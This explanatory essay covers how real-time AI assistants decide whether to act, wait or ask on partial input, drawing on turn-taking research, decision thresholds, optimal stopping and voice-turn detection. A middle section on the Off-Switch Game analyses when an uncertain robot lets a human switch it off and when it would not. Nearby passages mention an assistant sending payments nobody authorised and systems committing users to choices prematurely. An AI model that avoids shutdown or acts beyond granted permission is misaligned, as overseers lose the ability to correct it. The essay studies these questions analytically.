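# AI assistants that must act before the human has finished

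## Why some assistants cannot wait for the whole request

Most AI assistants start work once they have a complete request, such as a typed question. A smaller group has to act earlier, while the person is still talking, playing music or driving. This group includes telephone voice agents, live translators, programs that accompany a musician, and driving aids. Their designers must decide how much the system needs to know about what a person means before it acts.

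Suppose a caller tells a clinic's voice agent, "I'd like to move my appointment to Thursday," and stops talking. The caller may have finished, or may be looking at a calendar and about to add "no, Friday".

An interpreter working from German hears *während man sich im Kongress nicht auf ein Vorgehen*, roughly "while they in Congress not on a course of action". An English clause needs its verb early, but the German verb here, *einigen* ("agree"), comes at the end. The example is from *STACL* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2018), a paper on machine translation that runs while the speaker is still talking.

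Some programs supply chords while a pianist improvises a melody. The program has to choose the next chord before the pianist plays the note it will accompany, because both must sound on the next beat.

A car is travelling at 50 km/h towards a van that has stopped 40 metres ahead. The driver's foot has not moved. The driver may not have seen the van, or may have seen it and be about to steer round it.

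All four systems have only *partial input*, which is what the person has said, played or done so far, with more still to come. Each must eventually *commit*, which means doing something it can no longer silently change, such as speaking a word or sounding a chord. *Anticipation* means acting on a prediction of what the person will say or do next, as when an interpreter says "agree" before hearing *einigen*. *Deference* means leaving the next move, or the final say, to the person, as when the voice agent keeps quiet a little longer or the car leaves the braking to the driver. Deference tends to add delay. The usual measure of this delay is *latency*, the time between what the person does and the system's response to it. Anticipation can reduce latency, but the prediction may be wrong.

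### How much time there is

People leave little time between turns in conversation. *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation* (Stivers et al., 2009) compared ten languages, from those of traditional indigenous communities to major world languages. In every one, speakers avoided talking over each other and kept the silences between turns short. A later review, *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations*, reports that the average gap before the answer to a yes-or-no question in that study was 208 milliseconds (ms), ranging from 7 ms for Japanese speakers to 469 ms for Danish speakers. The figure usually quoted is 200 ms, but it depends on the sample. Another review, *Human turn-taking development*, cites a more recent study of 24 languages with an average of only 59 ms.

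People need about 200 ms to respond to any signal, even an expected one, according to *Gesture, spatial cognition and the evolution of language*. *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language* (Levinson and Torreira, 2015) puts the time needed to prepare a single word at 600 ms or more, so listeners cannot be waiting for silence before they work out what to say. Levinson and Torreira calculate that even choosing between two prepared replies after a silence would take 550 ms. Listeners need about 200 ms to recognise the silence, because some consonants contain silences nearly that long, and another 350 ms to choose. Yet 70 to 82 per cent of replies begin within 500 ms.

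Critics of this account pointed out that 41 to 45 per cent of gaps are longer than 200 ms, which might give a listener time to react to the silence, or to a change in the voice just before it. Levinson and Torreira largely accept that listeners react to the voice, but reject the claim that they react to the silence. This dispute is about how listeners know when to start speaking, and it gives little support to the idea that they wait for the other person to stop before preparing a reply. If a reply takes 600 ms to prepare and arrives 500 ms after the other person stops, the listener must have begun preparing it before the stop, so ordinary human conversation already relies on anticipation.

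Voice agents take longer than people to reply. *Perfecting Human—AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues, 2026) describes the telephone agent that Hippocratic AI runs for patients. The target is less than about a second between the end of the patient's speech and the first sound of the reply. Detecting the end of the speech and finishing the transcript takes 150 to 300 ms, the language model is allowed about 500 ms to produce its first piece of text, and the speech synthesiser takes 100 to 200 ms. The total is 750 ms to a second, roughly four or five times the usual gap between human speakers. Between people, a silence of 700 ms or more tends to precede an unwelcome answer. Callers may not interpret a machine's pause that way, but Mukherjee and colleagues report that people interrupt slow agents more or lose interest in the call.

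Interpreters can wait only seconds before translating what a speaker says. *A new perspective on models and theories of simultaneous interpreting* collects several estimates of this lag, with 2 to 3 seconds a common figure. The lag can vary within one speech from half a second to 6 seconds towards the end of difficult passages. In one older study in the review, interpreters were 5 words behind a speaker at 95 words a minute and 8.5 words behind at 164, which is about 3.1 seconds in both cases. Two data points are limited evidence, but they fit the idea that interpreters keep a steady lag in time more than in number of words.

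Musicians can tolerate delays of only a few hundredths of a second. Even players in the same room hear each other slightly late, since sound takes about 10 ms to travel three and a half metres. *On the relation between the fields of Networked Music Performances, Ubiquitous Music* puts the limit for stable playing at 20 to 30 ms, equivalent to standing 8 to 10 metres apart. Much of the evidence for such limits comes from people clapping together over a network. In *Impact of Audio Delay and Quality in Network Music Performance*, Tsioutas, Xylomenos and Doumanis (2025) instead had 11 pairs of musicians play pieces of their own choice with delays of up to 60 ms. They concluded from the musicians' questionnaire answers that the pairs could stay together at delays of up to 40 ms.

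Questionnaires may understate how much delay affects musicians. Washburn, Wright and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal Coordination in Piano Duet Networked Music Performance (NMP)*, recorded the keypresses of 12 pairs of pianists at added delays of 10, 20 and 40 ms. As the delay increased, partners played less closely in time and their tempo slowed, even though musicians can apparently tolerate 40 ms.

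These limits are for people playing with people, but they are enough to rule out an accompanist that only reacts. *ReaLJam* (Scarlatos, Roberts and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a person plays a melody in a web browser and a model on a server adds chords. Most of the server's replies came back within 100 ms, which is quick for a network service but may still be more than twice the delay that the musicians in Athens could tolerate. A program that chose each chord after hearing the note would repeatedly be late. *Streaming Generation for Music Accompaniment* (2025) therefore treats prediction as a way to make up for the system's own delay.

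At 50 km/h the car covers 13.9 metres a second, so it would reach the van 40 metres ahead in 2.9 seconds. If the brakes can reduce its speed by 8 metres per second every second, the stopping distance is the speed squared divided by twice that deceleration, or about 12 metres. Braking must therefore begin within 2 seconds. At 100 km/h the car would reach the van in 1.4 seconds and need 48 metres to stop, so it could no longer stop in time.

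### What separates the settings

It helps a designer to know whether a deadline is set by outside conditions or by people's preferences, as well as how long it is. Distance and speed fix the car's deadline, and the driver's preferences can't change it. Musicians have a real beat to follow, but how closely they must hit it depends partly on the kind of music they want to make. For *Real time in different spacetime*, Adams (2026) interviewed 15 people experienced in playing together over networks. The jazz musicians often wanted delays below 30 ms to keep the groove, while open improvisers were readier to accept looser timing and build it into the music.

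Conversation is an intermediate case. It still works when a reply takes a second, but Stivers and colleagues found a preference for short gaps in every language they tested. This strong preference does allow for longer gaps when there is a reason. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026), a test for voice agents, allows an agent more time on turns where it has to call other software. Interpreters must follow the speaker's pace, but they choose how far to lag behind, up to the limit of their memory.

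It also matters whether the system can take its output back. ReaLJam shows upcoming chords falling down the screen towards a picture of a keyboard. The more distant chords are half transparent, and the model may still replace them. The nearer ones are fixed, so that the pianist has time to react to them. The boundary between the two is a *commit point*, the moment after which the system can no longer revise a planned action. Speech has no such preview, so an interpreter or a voice agent that has said the wrong word can only correct it aloud, and the listener hears both versions.

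Braking can't be fully undone, because releasing the brakes doesn't restore the speed a car has lost or take back the fright it gave the driver behind. Waiting can be irreversible too. If the car does nothing for two seconds after the moment described above, it can no longer stop short of the van. Doing nothing is often the cautious choice for a voice agent, but in a car it may be the hardest choice to undo.

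Tasks also differ in whether the person acts at the same time as the assistant. In conversation people mostly take turns, and Levinson and Torreira find that overlaps fill less than 5 per cent of the stream of speech. Full-duplex models, which can listen and speak at the same time, exist partly to handle these overlaps. An interpreter's speech overlaps with the speaker's about 70 per cent of the time, but the speaker can usually carry on without attending to the translation. A pianist listens to the accompanist and changes the melody in response, so each has to predict a partner who is also predicting them. In a car, the driver and the machine may control the brakes and steering at the same time, and their commands can conflict.

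| Setting | Time available | Where the deadline comes from | Can the system take it back? | Is the person acting at the same time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice agent | About 0.2 s between people; under about 1 s as a target for an agent | Custom | Not once spoken | Mostly in turns |
| Interpreter | Usually 2–3 s | The speaker's pace and the interpreter's memory | Not once spoken | Yes, largely independently |
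| Accompanist | About 0.03–0.04 s | The beat, with some room for taste | Planned chords yes, sounded chords no | Yes, each adjusting to the other |
| Driving assistant | About 2 s to begin braking in the example | Speed and distance | The braking yes, the lost time or speed no | Yes, on the same controls |

### Too early and too late

Waiting for more input usually improves a system's guess but always leaves less time to act on it. The system can therefore fail by acting too early, on a wrong guess, or too late to help, and reducing one kind of failure tends to increase the other.

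People make both mistakes in conversation. Levinson and Torreira discuss a listener who took "biscuits" for the end of a turn and started talking just as the speaker added "and cheese". A voice agent that makes the same mistake with the clinic caller talks over "Friday" and may book the wrong day. Levinson and Torreira also describe a telephone caller who asked whether someone would be in the office on Monday and, after about two seconds of silence, answered their own question with "Probably not." If an agent spends those two seconds looking up a diary, the caller may already have assumed the answer is no.

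Ma and colleagues show how a translation system can commit too early, using a Chinese sentence about how the US authorities felt over a missing Saudi reporter. The word for the feeling comes last. Their system, running three words behind the speaker, correctly produced "very concerned" before that word arrived. When they changed the last word to "dissatisfied", the system still produced "very concerned", because the two sentences were identical up to the point where it committed. A version running five words behind got it right. A system can also commit too late. Waiting for the end of every sentence avoids such guesses but leaves the audience at least a sentence behind. A human interpreter who waits that long also has more to remember, and the strain can spoil the next sentence too.

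An AI accompanist that starts too early plays wrong chords. When Scarlatos and colleagues had their model play without listening first, its opening chord almost always clashed with the melody; after eight beats of listening, it almost always fitted. Only six musicians took part in the study, but the difference was large. An accompanist that responds too late leaves gaps in the music. *Real-Time Language Model Jamming* (2026) traces these gaps to moments when the server's reply is delayed and the system has no spare accompaniment ready. Preparing more accompaniment in advance fills more of the gaps, but it also makes every request slower, which can make the accompaniment late.

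The car brakes too early if it stops hard for the van while the driver is already moving into an empty lane. The driver loses speed unnecessarily, and the traffic behind has to react. The car brakes too late if it starts with 8 metres left when it needed 12. At 50 km/h, those 4 metres are a delay of 0.3 seconds, and the car hits the van at about 29 km/h.

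## Deciding whether to act, wait or ask

Designers weighed unwanted help against late help well before language models existed. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) described LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that worked alongside an email application. Each time the user opened a message, LookOut estimated from the text how likely the user was to want a meeting scheduled. It then filled in a calendar appointment, asked whether the user wanted one, or did nothing. Horvitz's rule for choosing among these three options is still in use, and recent frameworks such as *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) include it as a special case.

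### A threshold for acting

Leave out the question for now, so that the program can only act or hold off. The person either has the goal it guessed or doesn't, which makes four possible outcomes. Horvitz gives each one a utility, a number from 0 to 1 for how good the outcome is for the person. Take the clinic caller who asks for Thursday and then stops talking. With invented numbers, the utilities might be:

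| | Caller wants Thursday | Caller is about to change the day |
|---|---|---|
| Agent books Thursday now | 1 | 0 |
| Agent holds off | 0.5 | 1 |

If *p* is the probability that the caller wants Thursday, booking now has an expected utility of *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0, which is *p*. Holding off has an expected utility of *p* × 0.5 + (1 − *p*) × 1, which is 1 − 0.5*p*. The two are equal when *p* is 2/3, so the agent should book if *p* is higher than that and hold off if it is lower.

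The same step gives the general formula. Let *b* be the benefit of acting rather than holding off when the person wants the action (0.5 here), and *h* the harm of acting when they don't (1 here). Acting gains *b* with probability *p* and loses *h* with probability 1 − *p*. It breaks even when *p* × *b* = (1 − *p*) × *h*, which gives a threshold of *h* / (*h* + *b*). The threshold depends only on the ratio of harm to benefit. If a wrong booking does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, the agent needs to be at least 90 per cent sure.

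The threshold rises when the user is deep in another task, because an unwanted calendar window does more harm then. It falls when the user is in a hurry and would lose more by going without help they wanted. *PRISM* (2026), a design for assistants that offer help unprompted, similarly sets its threshold by how much harm false alarms and misses do. It runs a slower round of reasoning only when its estimate is close to the threshold, because a better estimate could then change the decision.

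The agent could also ask "Thursday, then?" This is slightly worse than booking when the caller wants Thursday, because it takes a moment of their time, but much better than booking when they don't. If asking has a utility of 0.9 in the first case and 0.8 in the second, it beats holding off once *p* passes 1/3, and booking beats asking only once *p* passes 8/9. There are now two thresholds instead of one, and the agent should ask in the wide range between them.

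If questions were more of a nuisance, with utilities of 0.7 and 0.5, that zone would disappear and asking would not be the best choice at any value of *p*. Some settings leave no time for a question. An accompanist can't ask the pianist about the next chord between two beats, and a car that must start braking within two seconds can hardly ask the driver.

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) turns the same idea into a procedure for agents built on language models. The model lists possible answers to a question, estimates how likely each is, and works out what it would do after receiving it. The question's value is the average utility of those actions, weighted by the likelihood of each answer, minus the expected utility of acting now. The agent asks only if that value exceeds the question's burden on the user, also measured in utility. At *p* = 0.8, booking now has an expected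 utility of 0.8 for the clinic agent. A truthful answer would let it do the right thing in either case, for a utility of 1, so the question is worth asking if its burden is less than 0.2.

People seem to follow something like this rule. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) gave 125 people scenes such as a customer asking a bartender what drinks there are. When participants didn't know what the customer liked, they tended to list every drink if there were only a few. If there were many, not knowing made them more likely to ask. In a second experiment, people rated how likely they were to ask before carrying out an instruction. Some uncertainty about what the speaker meant raised the rating by about 20 points out of 100, but more uncertainty raised it no further. Making mistakes more serious, for instance by having the person break down a door with a sledgehammer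 instead of opening a cabinet, added only 4 or 5 points. These situations were imagined, and the risk of real damage might have a larger effect.

### When more input is worth the wait

Horvitz treated timing mainly as a question of the user's attention. People needed more time with longer emails before they were ready for help, so LookOut waited longer before offering it. But when input is still arriving, waiting also gives a system more information, so it may not need to ask the user.

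Deciding when to stop observing and act is known in mathematics as an optimal stopping problem. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, gave a solution for two competing hypotheses, the sequential probability ratio test. For example, a system could use the test to decide whether a caller has finished or will go on. After each cue, it calculates how much more likely the cues so far are if the caller has finished than if the caller will go on. If this ratio rises above an upper limit, the system decides that the caller has finished, and if it falls below a lower limit, that the caller will go on. Otherwise it waits for another cue.

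If each cue points the right way three times in four, a cue for "finished" multiplies the ratio by 3 and a cue against divides it by 3. With limits of 27 and 1/27, the test stops when one side is three cues ahead. It is wrong one time in 28 and needs 5.6 cues on average, whereas a test with a fixed number of cues would need 11 to be as accurate. The saving comes from the easy cases, where the first three cues agree. A saving of this size is fairly typical. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sequential probability ratio test* puts the average saving at 50 per cent or more in many cases. Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that no test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true.

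The proof assumes independent observations and two exactly specified hypotheses. Words in a sentence are not independent, and a caller may want any of a dozen things. If the truth lies between the two hypotheses, the sequential test can need more observations on average than a test with a fixed sample size.

*The sequential probability ratio test* (2003), a set of lecture notes from MIT, assigns each observation a penalty in the same units as the loss from a wrong decision. By this reasoning, a system should keep listening as long as the expected reduction in loss from errors is greater than the penalty for the delay. The time it has already spent waiting doesn't count, because it can't get that time back.

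In an invented example, a system assigns the right goal a probability of 0.60 after three words, 0.85 after five and 0.97 after seven. Its expected loss is the chance of an error times the penalty for an error, plus 1 for each two-word wait.

| Words heard | Belief in the right goal | Cost of waiting | Expected loss if an error costs 10 | Expected loss if an error costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.60 | 0 | 4.0 | 1.2 |
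| 5 | 0.85 | 1 | 2.5 | 1.45 |
| 7 | 0.97 | 2 | 2.3 | 2.09 |

If the penalty for an error is 10, the first wait reduces the expected penalty by 2.5 and the second by 1.2. Both reductions exceed the penalty of 1 for each wait, so the system should hear all seven words. If an undo button lowers the penalty for an error to 3, the first wait saves only 0.75, and the system should act after three words, even though it will be wrong 40 per cent of the time. It should act after five words when the penalty for an error is between 4 and about 8.3. The same model with the same probability estimates should therefore act sooner when the person can easily correct a mistake.

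In the example, each wait brings some improvement, which isn't always true of real listening. In the German sentence from the previous section, the words before the verb may give little evidence of what the verb will be. Suppose belief stayed at 0.60 after five words and then rose to 0.97 after seven. A system that looked only one step ahead would act at once, with an expected loss of 4.0, because the first wait would add 1 to the loss without raising its belief. Waiting through both steps would reduce the expected loss to 2.3. A good stopping rule therefore has to estimate when the useful words will come, as well as how useful the next word will be.

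Asking takes time too, especially if the person is busy elsewhere. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models an agent that can search for a missing requirement itself or ask someone who may not be available. Another search is worthwhile if it costs less than its chance of success multiplied by the cost of getting an answer and waiting for it. If the agent hasn't asked yet, a successful search also saves the fee for submitting the question. In the model's example, the agent asks immediately if that fee is 1.5 or less, after three failed searches if it is 8, and after six if it is 60.

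### Leaving the decision to the person

An assistant has a stronger reason than politeness to defer to the human. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that works for a human but is unsure what the human wants. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce what it plans to do and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

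Suppose the planned action is worth 10 to the human with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once is worth 8 − 4 = 4 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits, a human who knows what they want allows the good action and stops the bad one, so waiting is worth 8. A robot whose only goal is to serve the human's interests therefore does better by deferring, even without a rule requiring obedience. If it were certain that the action was good, waiting would gain it nothing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, in general, deferring to a rational human never lowers the expected value, and raises it whenever the robot is unsure whether the action would help or harm.

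This depends on the human judging well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not give the toddler an off switch. With the numbers above, if the human decides wrongly with probability *e*, waiting is worth 8 − 12*e* and stops being worthwhile once *e* passes one third. In their own model, errors reduce the value of waiting less because the human errs mostly when little is at stake, but whether the robot should defer still depends on how its uncertainty compares with the human's reliability. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a related result: if the human is not fully rational, the robot leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the human wants.

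*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes a trade-off in how uncertain a robot should be. Too little uncertainty gives the robot less reason to let a fallible human stop it, but too much makes it too inefficient to be useful. In the original model, the robot did the most good when its uncertainty matched its evidence. The more actions it had to choose from, the more it lost by exaggerating its uncertainty.

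The game also doesn't model time, so waiting carries no penalty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave decisions that unfold over time to future work. Suppose the human answers in time only with probability *r*. If the robot treats silence as a refusal, waiting is worth 8*r*, which is better than acting at once only if *r* is above one half. If it treats silence as consent, waiting is worth 4 + 4*r*, minus any loss from the delay. Treating silence as consent does better in this example, but a human who answers too late loses the veto.

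Neither version works well for the car approaching the stopped van. The game gives switching off a fixed value of 0, but in the car, doing nothing gets worse with every metre. The driver's silence is also weak evidence. In the game, a human who leaves the switch alone gives evidence that the action is good, but a driver with half a second to react may not have noticed anything. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the robot has no reason to wait for a switch-off that is unrelated to the value of the action, such as one caused by lightning. It also has no reason to wait for a correction that always comes too late.

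The argument for deference therefore holds only before the commit point. A designer who wants the person to have a real veto has to build one in, for example by delaying the action, making it easy to undo, or, in a car, letting the driver and the machine share control of the steering.

Expected benefit is also a poor substitute for permission. An assistant that acts whenever its estimate of the benefit passes a threshold could send a payment that nobody had authorised. *Proactive Service Agents* keeps permissions in a separate ledger. When the assistant asks a question, the ledger changes only if the answer contains verified permission.

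### When the person has not decided yet

A person may not yet have a goal for the system to find, although the discussion so far has assumed one. Two clinic callers may sound the same to the agent because both say "Thursday" and stop. One may have settled on Friday and be about to say so, while the other may be looking at a calendar and not yet know which day would suit.

In *Position: Alignment has a Fantasia Problem*, Jo, De Simone and colleagues (2026) call it a "Fantasia interaction" when an AI system treats a prompt as a full statement of intent and makes decisions the user has not yet made. The name comes from the Disney film in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to carry water, falls asleep, and wakes in a flooded room. They describe three ways this can go wrong. The system may carry out the request before the user has worked out what they want. The user may be pleased at the time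 but worse off later. Or the user may anchor on the first suggestion and not consider better ones.

Anchoring causes the most trouble of these for Horvitz's rule, which assumes the goal stays fixed while the system estimates its probability. If the agent says "I have Thursday at ten", the undecided caller may agree because agreeing is easiest. The agent's guess then looks correct, and a system that learns from such replies will become more confident in guessing early.

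Jo and colleagues propose that the system first estimate how far the user has got with the task, then choose the kind of help that suits that stage. A writer still looking for an angle would get questions or a few possible framings, and one with a full outline would get a draft. The system should minimise the expected loss from a wrong response plus a weighted penalty for finding out more. This has the same form as the stopping rule, but the loss now includes the harm of settling something too soon. For the undecided caller, a list of available appointments or a few seconds of silence may be more useful than proposing Thursday.

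The position paper offers mostly qualitative evidence on AI systems. It reports tests of two models trained to collaborate or to ask clarifying questions. One often produced finished work too early, and the other tended to ask generic questions that held the user up. These tests show that the problem can occur even in systems designed to avoid something similar, but not how often. The paper also acknowledges that many users want quick answers with little effort, and that a system that makes people reflect can become paternalistic. The case for holding back is stronger when the system sends emails or buys things, because the paper warns that acting too soon in those cases could cause irreversible harm.

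### Unknown costs and unreliable confidence

The threshold and the stopping rule both depend on numbers that designers rarely have. Nobody knows exactly how much an interruption bothers a particular caller, or how bad a wrong booking is compared with a slow one. LookOut let users set the utilities themselves or set the two thresholds directly, but few people would know what to enter.

A rough range is often enough, though. If the harm of a wrong action is between one and three times the benefit of a right one, the threshold lies between 0.5 and 0.75, and the choice is in doubt only when the assistant's confidence falls inside that range. In the table above, waiting for seven words is right whether the harm of an error is 9 or 900.

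Designers can also measure the trade-off between task performance and demands on users' attention without deciding how much that attention is worth. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, tested eight language models on customer-service tasks with simulated users. Limiting an agent to between one and three questions cut the demands on users' attention by 36 to 73 per cent, and the agents kept 86 to 94 per cent of the task reward they earned with no limit. Because users value their attention differently, the researchers report the break-even value at which two ways of asking are equally good. Users who value their attention more than that should prefer the agent that asks less.

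A fixed confidence threshold implicitly assumes a particular penalty for asking. In a guessing game that Dong and colleagues ran with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best threshold was 0.9 when the penalty per question was 0.01, and 0.5 when the penalty was 0.10. Their method, which uses the penalty directly, did better than the best tuned alternative at the lower penalties, scoring 5.01 against 3.65 at a penalty of 0.05. It did worse at 0.10, scoring 1.38 against 2.28, and at 0.20 it scored −0.96, when never asking would have scored 0. An agent with accurate estimates should not, on average, do worse than one that never asks, so the model probably overestimated how much its questions would help.

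That objection is about calibration, and it is the more serious of the two. A model is well calibrated if the things it calls 80 per cent likely are true 80 per cent of the time. In a test of question answering, *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol stated about 98 per cent confidence and was right about 82 per cent of the time. The clinic agent should book above 89 per cent and ask below it, so an error of that size would make it book when it should ask, and nearly one in five of those bookings would be wrong. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the test's easier condition and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) compared 15 models on 200 questions and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and that newer models were not always better calibrated than older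 ones.

A single confidence score can also mix up two kinds of doubt. An agent told to "find me a shirt" may be unsure because hundreds of shirts are similar, or because nobody has told it the size, and only the missing size calls for a question. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, had models report separately how confident they were in the next action and how incomplete the request seemed. On simulated household tasks, half of them deliberately underspecified, this scored 73 per cent higher than a method with one confidence score on a combined measure of asking when needed and not asking otherwise.

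Calibration on complete questions may not predict calibration on partial input. In *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models clues to a city one at a time and asked for a guess after each. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, was right about 15 per cent of the time overall. Its stated confidence was off by an average of 75 percentage points and did not tend to rise as the clues came in. The researchers then used the probability the model gave that the clues so far left only one possible answer. This measure did tend to rise with each clue, and its average error was lower, at 35 points, but that is still far too large for a threshold at 89 per cent.

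If a model is consistently overconfident, a designer can correct for it. The system records how often the model was right when its confidence was 98 per cent, and uses that figure in place of the model's own. The records have to come from the same task and the same stage of the input, because a correction based on complete sentences may be wrong when the model has received only three words.

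## Judging whether a speaker has finished

When the clinic caller says "I'd like to move my appointment to Thursday" and stops, the voice agent must decide whether it is its turn to speak. Engineers call this *end-of-turn detection*. The agent makes this decision at every pause in the call, so even a small error rate soon produces an interruption or an awkward silence. The main methods use silence alone, the caller's words and intonation, or the continuous sound of both speakers.

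### Waiting for silence

The simplest detector estimates from sound whether anyone is speaking and signals that the turn is over after a set time without speech. OpenAI's developer guide *Voice activity detection (VAD)* gives this as the default for spoken conversations in the company's Realtime service, with a wait of 500 ms in its example. Developers can change the wait and how loud a sound must be to count as speech.

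Inoue, Jiang and colleagues (2024) report in *Real-time and Continuous Turn-taking Prediction Using Voice Activity Projection* that many systems wait through a silence, usually of 1 or 2 seconds, before treating a turn as finished. They point out that in human conversation, pauses within a turn are usually longer than pauses between turns, so no single waiting time can separate the two.

Suppose a caller pauses twice in each turn, and 30 per cent of those pauses last more than 500 ms. A detector that treats 500 ms of silence as the end of a turn would interrupt about half of the turns (1 − 0.7² = 0.51). If only 10 per cent of the pauses last more than a second, waiting one second would reduce that to 19 per cent. But every reply would come half a second later, even to callers who had plainly finished. With the times Hippocratic AI allows for its language model and speech synthesiser, the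 reply would start 1.6 to 1.7 seconds after the caller stopped, instead of 1.1 to 1.2. Callers who pause often, such as people who stutter, would still get the most interruptions.

### Listening to words and intonation

A better detector would recognize that "I'd like to move my appointment to" is unfinished. One way to build it is to give a language model the transcript so far and measure how likely the sentence is to end there, according to the model. *HiThink Turn* (Chen, Yang et al., 2026) used a score of this kind to label speech for training its own detector. The score was the total probability that the next token would be an end marker or sentence-ending punctuation, such as a full stop or question mark. Speech that scored above 0.25 counted as complete, speech below 0.01 counted as incomplete, and a larger language model reviewed the cases in between.

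OpenAI's word-based detector estimates the probability that the user has finished, and the system uses this to decide how long to wait. In OpenAI's example, the user trails off with "uhhm", so the probability is low and the system waits longer. Developers can also choose how eager the system should be to reply. This resembles the stopping rule in the previous section, with the eagerness setting in place of the penalty for delay. But this detector may be slower than one that measures only silence.

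Detectors can also differ in which mistakes they make more often. In a test by Chen, Yang and colleagues on English speech, a detector working from a transcript recognised 95.6 per cent of complete utterances but only 76.6 per cent of incomplete ones, so an agent using it would tend to interrupt. HiThink Turn, which works from the sound, recognised 87.7 per cent of complete utterances and 96 per cent of incomplete ones, so an agent using it would more often hesitate. Adding 0.3 seconds of silence to the complete utterances that HiThink Turn had got wrong corrected 61.5 per cent of those errors, which suggests that it was using the sound at the end of the utterance as well as the words.

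Words and grammar can't show whether the caller in the clinic example has finished, because the sentence is complete whether or not "no, Friday" comes next. A complete sentence may also need no reply, as when a caller looking at a calendar murmurs "Thursday's my sister's birthday." HiThink Turn therefore has separate labels for complete speech that calls for a response and complete speech that doesn't.

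### Predicting who will speak next

The detectors described so far judge whether the current speaker has finished. *Voice activity projection* instead continuously predicts who will be speaking over the next two seconds. The model that Inoue and colleagues describe takes in the sound of both speakers on separate channels, with no transcript. It divides the next two seconds into four stretches of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 seconds. Each speaker can be either talking or silent in each stretch, which gives 2⁸, or 256, possible patterns, and the model assigns a probability to each pattern.

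To decide, a system can add up each speaker's probabilities over the first two stretches. If the caller is talking now but the agent is the more likely speaker over the next 600 ms, the system predicts a change of turn. The two later stretches give an earlier but less certain warning. In one conversation that Inoue and colleagues show, the forecast for the second speaker rose just before the first had finished, which could let an agent start preparing its reply early.

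The test used 2,394 silences, each longer than a quarter of a second, from Japanese conversations with a travel agency. For each silence, the model had to predict whether the same person would go on or the other would start. Its accuracy, averaged over the two kinds of case, was about 76 per cent, compared with 50 for guessing. The test was fairly lenient, because the model could use the silence itself as evidence. In a call with 20 such pauses, this error rate would mean about five wrong decisions.

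*Visual Cues Support Robust Turn-taking Prediction in Noise* (2025) explains that the first version of the model relied on being told who the current speaker was, so it in effect knew when each turn ended. Later versions, including the one Inoue and colleagues tested, use separate channels and don't need this. They still predict only when people will make sound, and a caller who is waiting for an answer may sound much the same as one who has paused to think.

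### Models with no separate turn detector

All these methods leave the decision to a component much simpler than the language model that writes the reply. *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* (Uberti and Malkani, 2026) describes this problem at OpenAI, where the turn detector was a tiny model and the far larger language model couldn't start until the detector had decided. Full-duplex models don't use a turn detector. They take in sound continuously and produce either speech or silence for each short slice of it.

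Moshi, released in 2024, was an early example. *An LLM Is All You Need* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how its developers further trained a text model with 7 billion parameters on 7 million hours of transcribed audio. Every 80 ms, Moshi predicts its own next piece of text and the sound of both speakers. Nothing in it marks the end of a turn, so any turn-taking comes from imitating the timing of recorded conversations. In tests reported in *D2* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), Moshi took its turn every time the user finished, but it also started talking in every artificial pause.

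Chen, He and colleagues' model makes the decision to speak explicit again. Every 80 ms it produces a piece of text or a timing symbol, and fixed rules limit the choice. While the model is silent, for example, it can only stay silent or start its turn. This prevents a stray word while the user is talking and lets engineers see when the model decided to speak. Of the open-source systems they compared, it was the least likely to start talking when a user merely paused.

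In May 2026, Thinking Machines Lab's *Interaction Models* introduced a larger system that divides time into "micro-turns" of 200 ms. The model takes in 200 ms of sound, video or text, produces 200 ms of output, which may be silence, and repeats. Because input and output alternate so quickly, the model can detect an interruption while it is talking, or speak while the user is talking, as live translation requires.

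Working at this pace leaves little time for hard problems, so a second model handles them in the background. The fast model sends it the whole conversation and keeps talking to the user. As results come back, it works them into the conversation at a suitable moment. On a test of spoken reasoning, the fast model scored 75.7 per cent alone and 96.5 per cent with the background model.

The fast model took its turn after an average delay of 0.40 seconds, compared with 0.57 to 2.14 seconds for rival models in their fast settings. It also averaged 77.8 on a test of how models handle interruptions, acknowledgements and speech not meant for them, while the next best model averaged 54.3. The test plays recorded audio, so the people speaking can't react to what the model does. Thinking Machines Lab had larger models, but they were too slow to use in this way.

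OpenAI followed in July with GPT-Live, which now runs ChatGPT's voice mode. *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) describes a model that decides many times a second whether to speak, listen, pause, interrupt or use a tool. Like the Thinking Machines system, it passes harder work to another model, initially GPT-5.5, and keeps talking in the meantime.

The developer version of GPT-Live-1 came out in September. It scored 30 percentage points higher than GPT-Realtime-2.1 on a full-duplex test, according to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026). Speak, which makes a language tutor, found in early trials that the tutor interrupted learners almost 80 per cent less often than with earlier turn-based systems. This was a demanding case because learners often pause to search for a foreign word.

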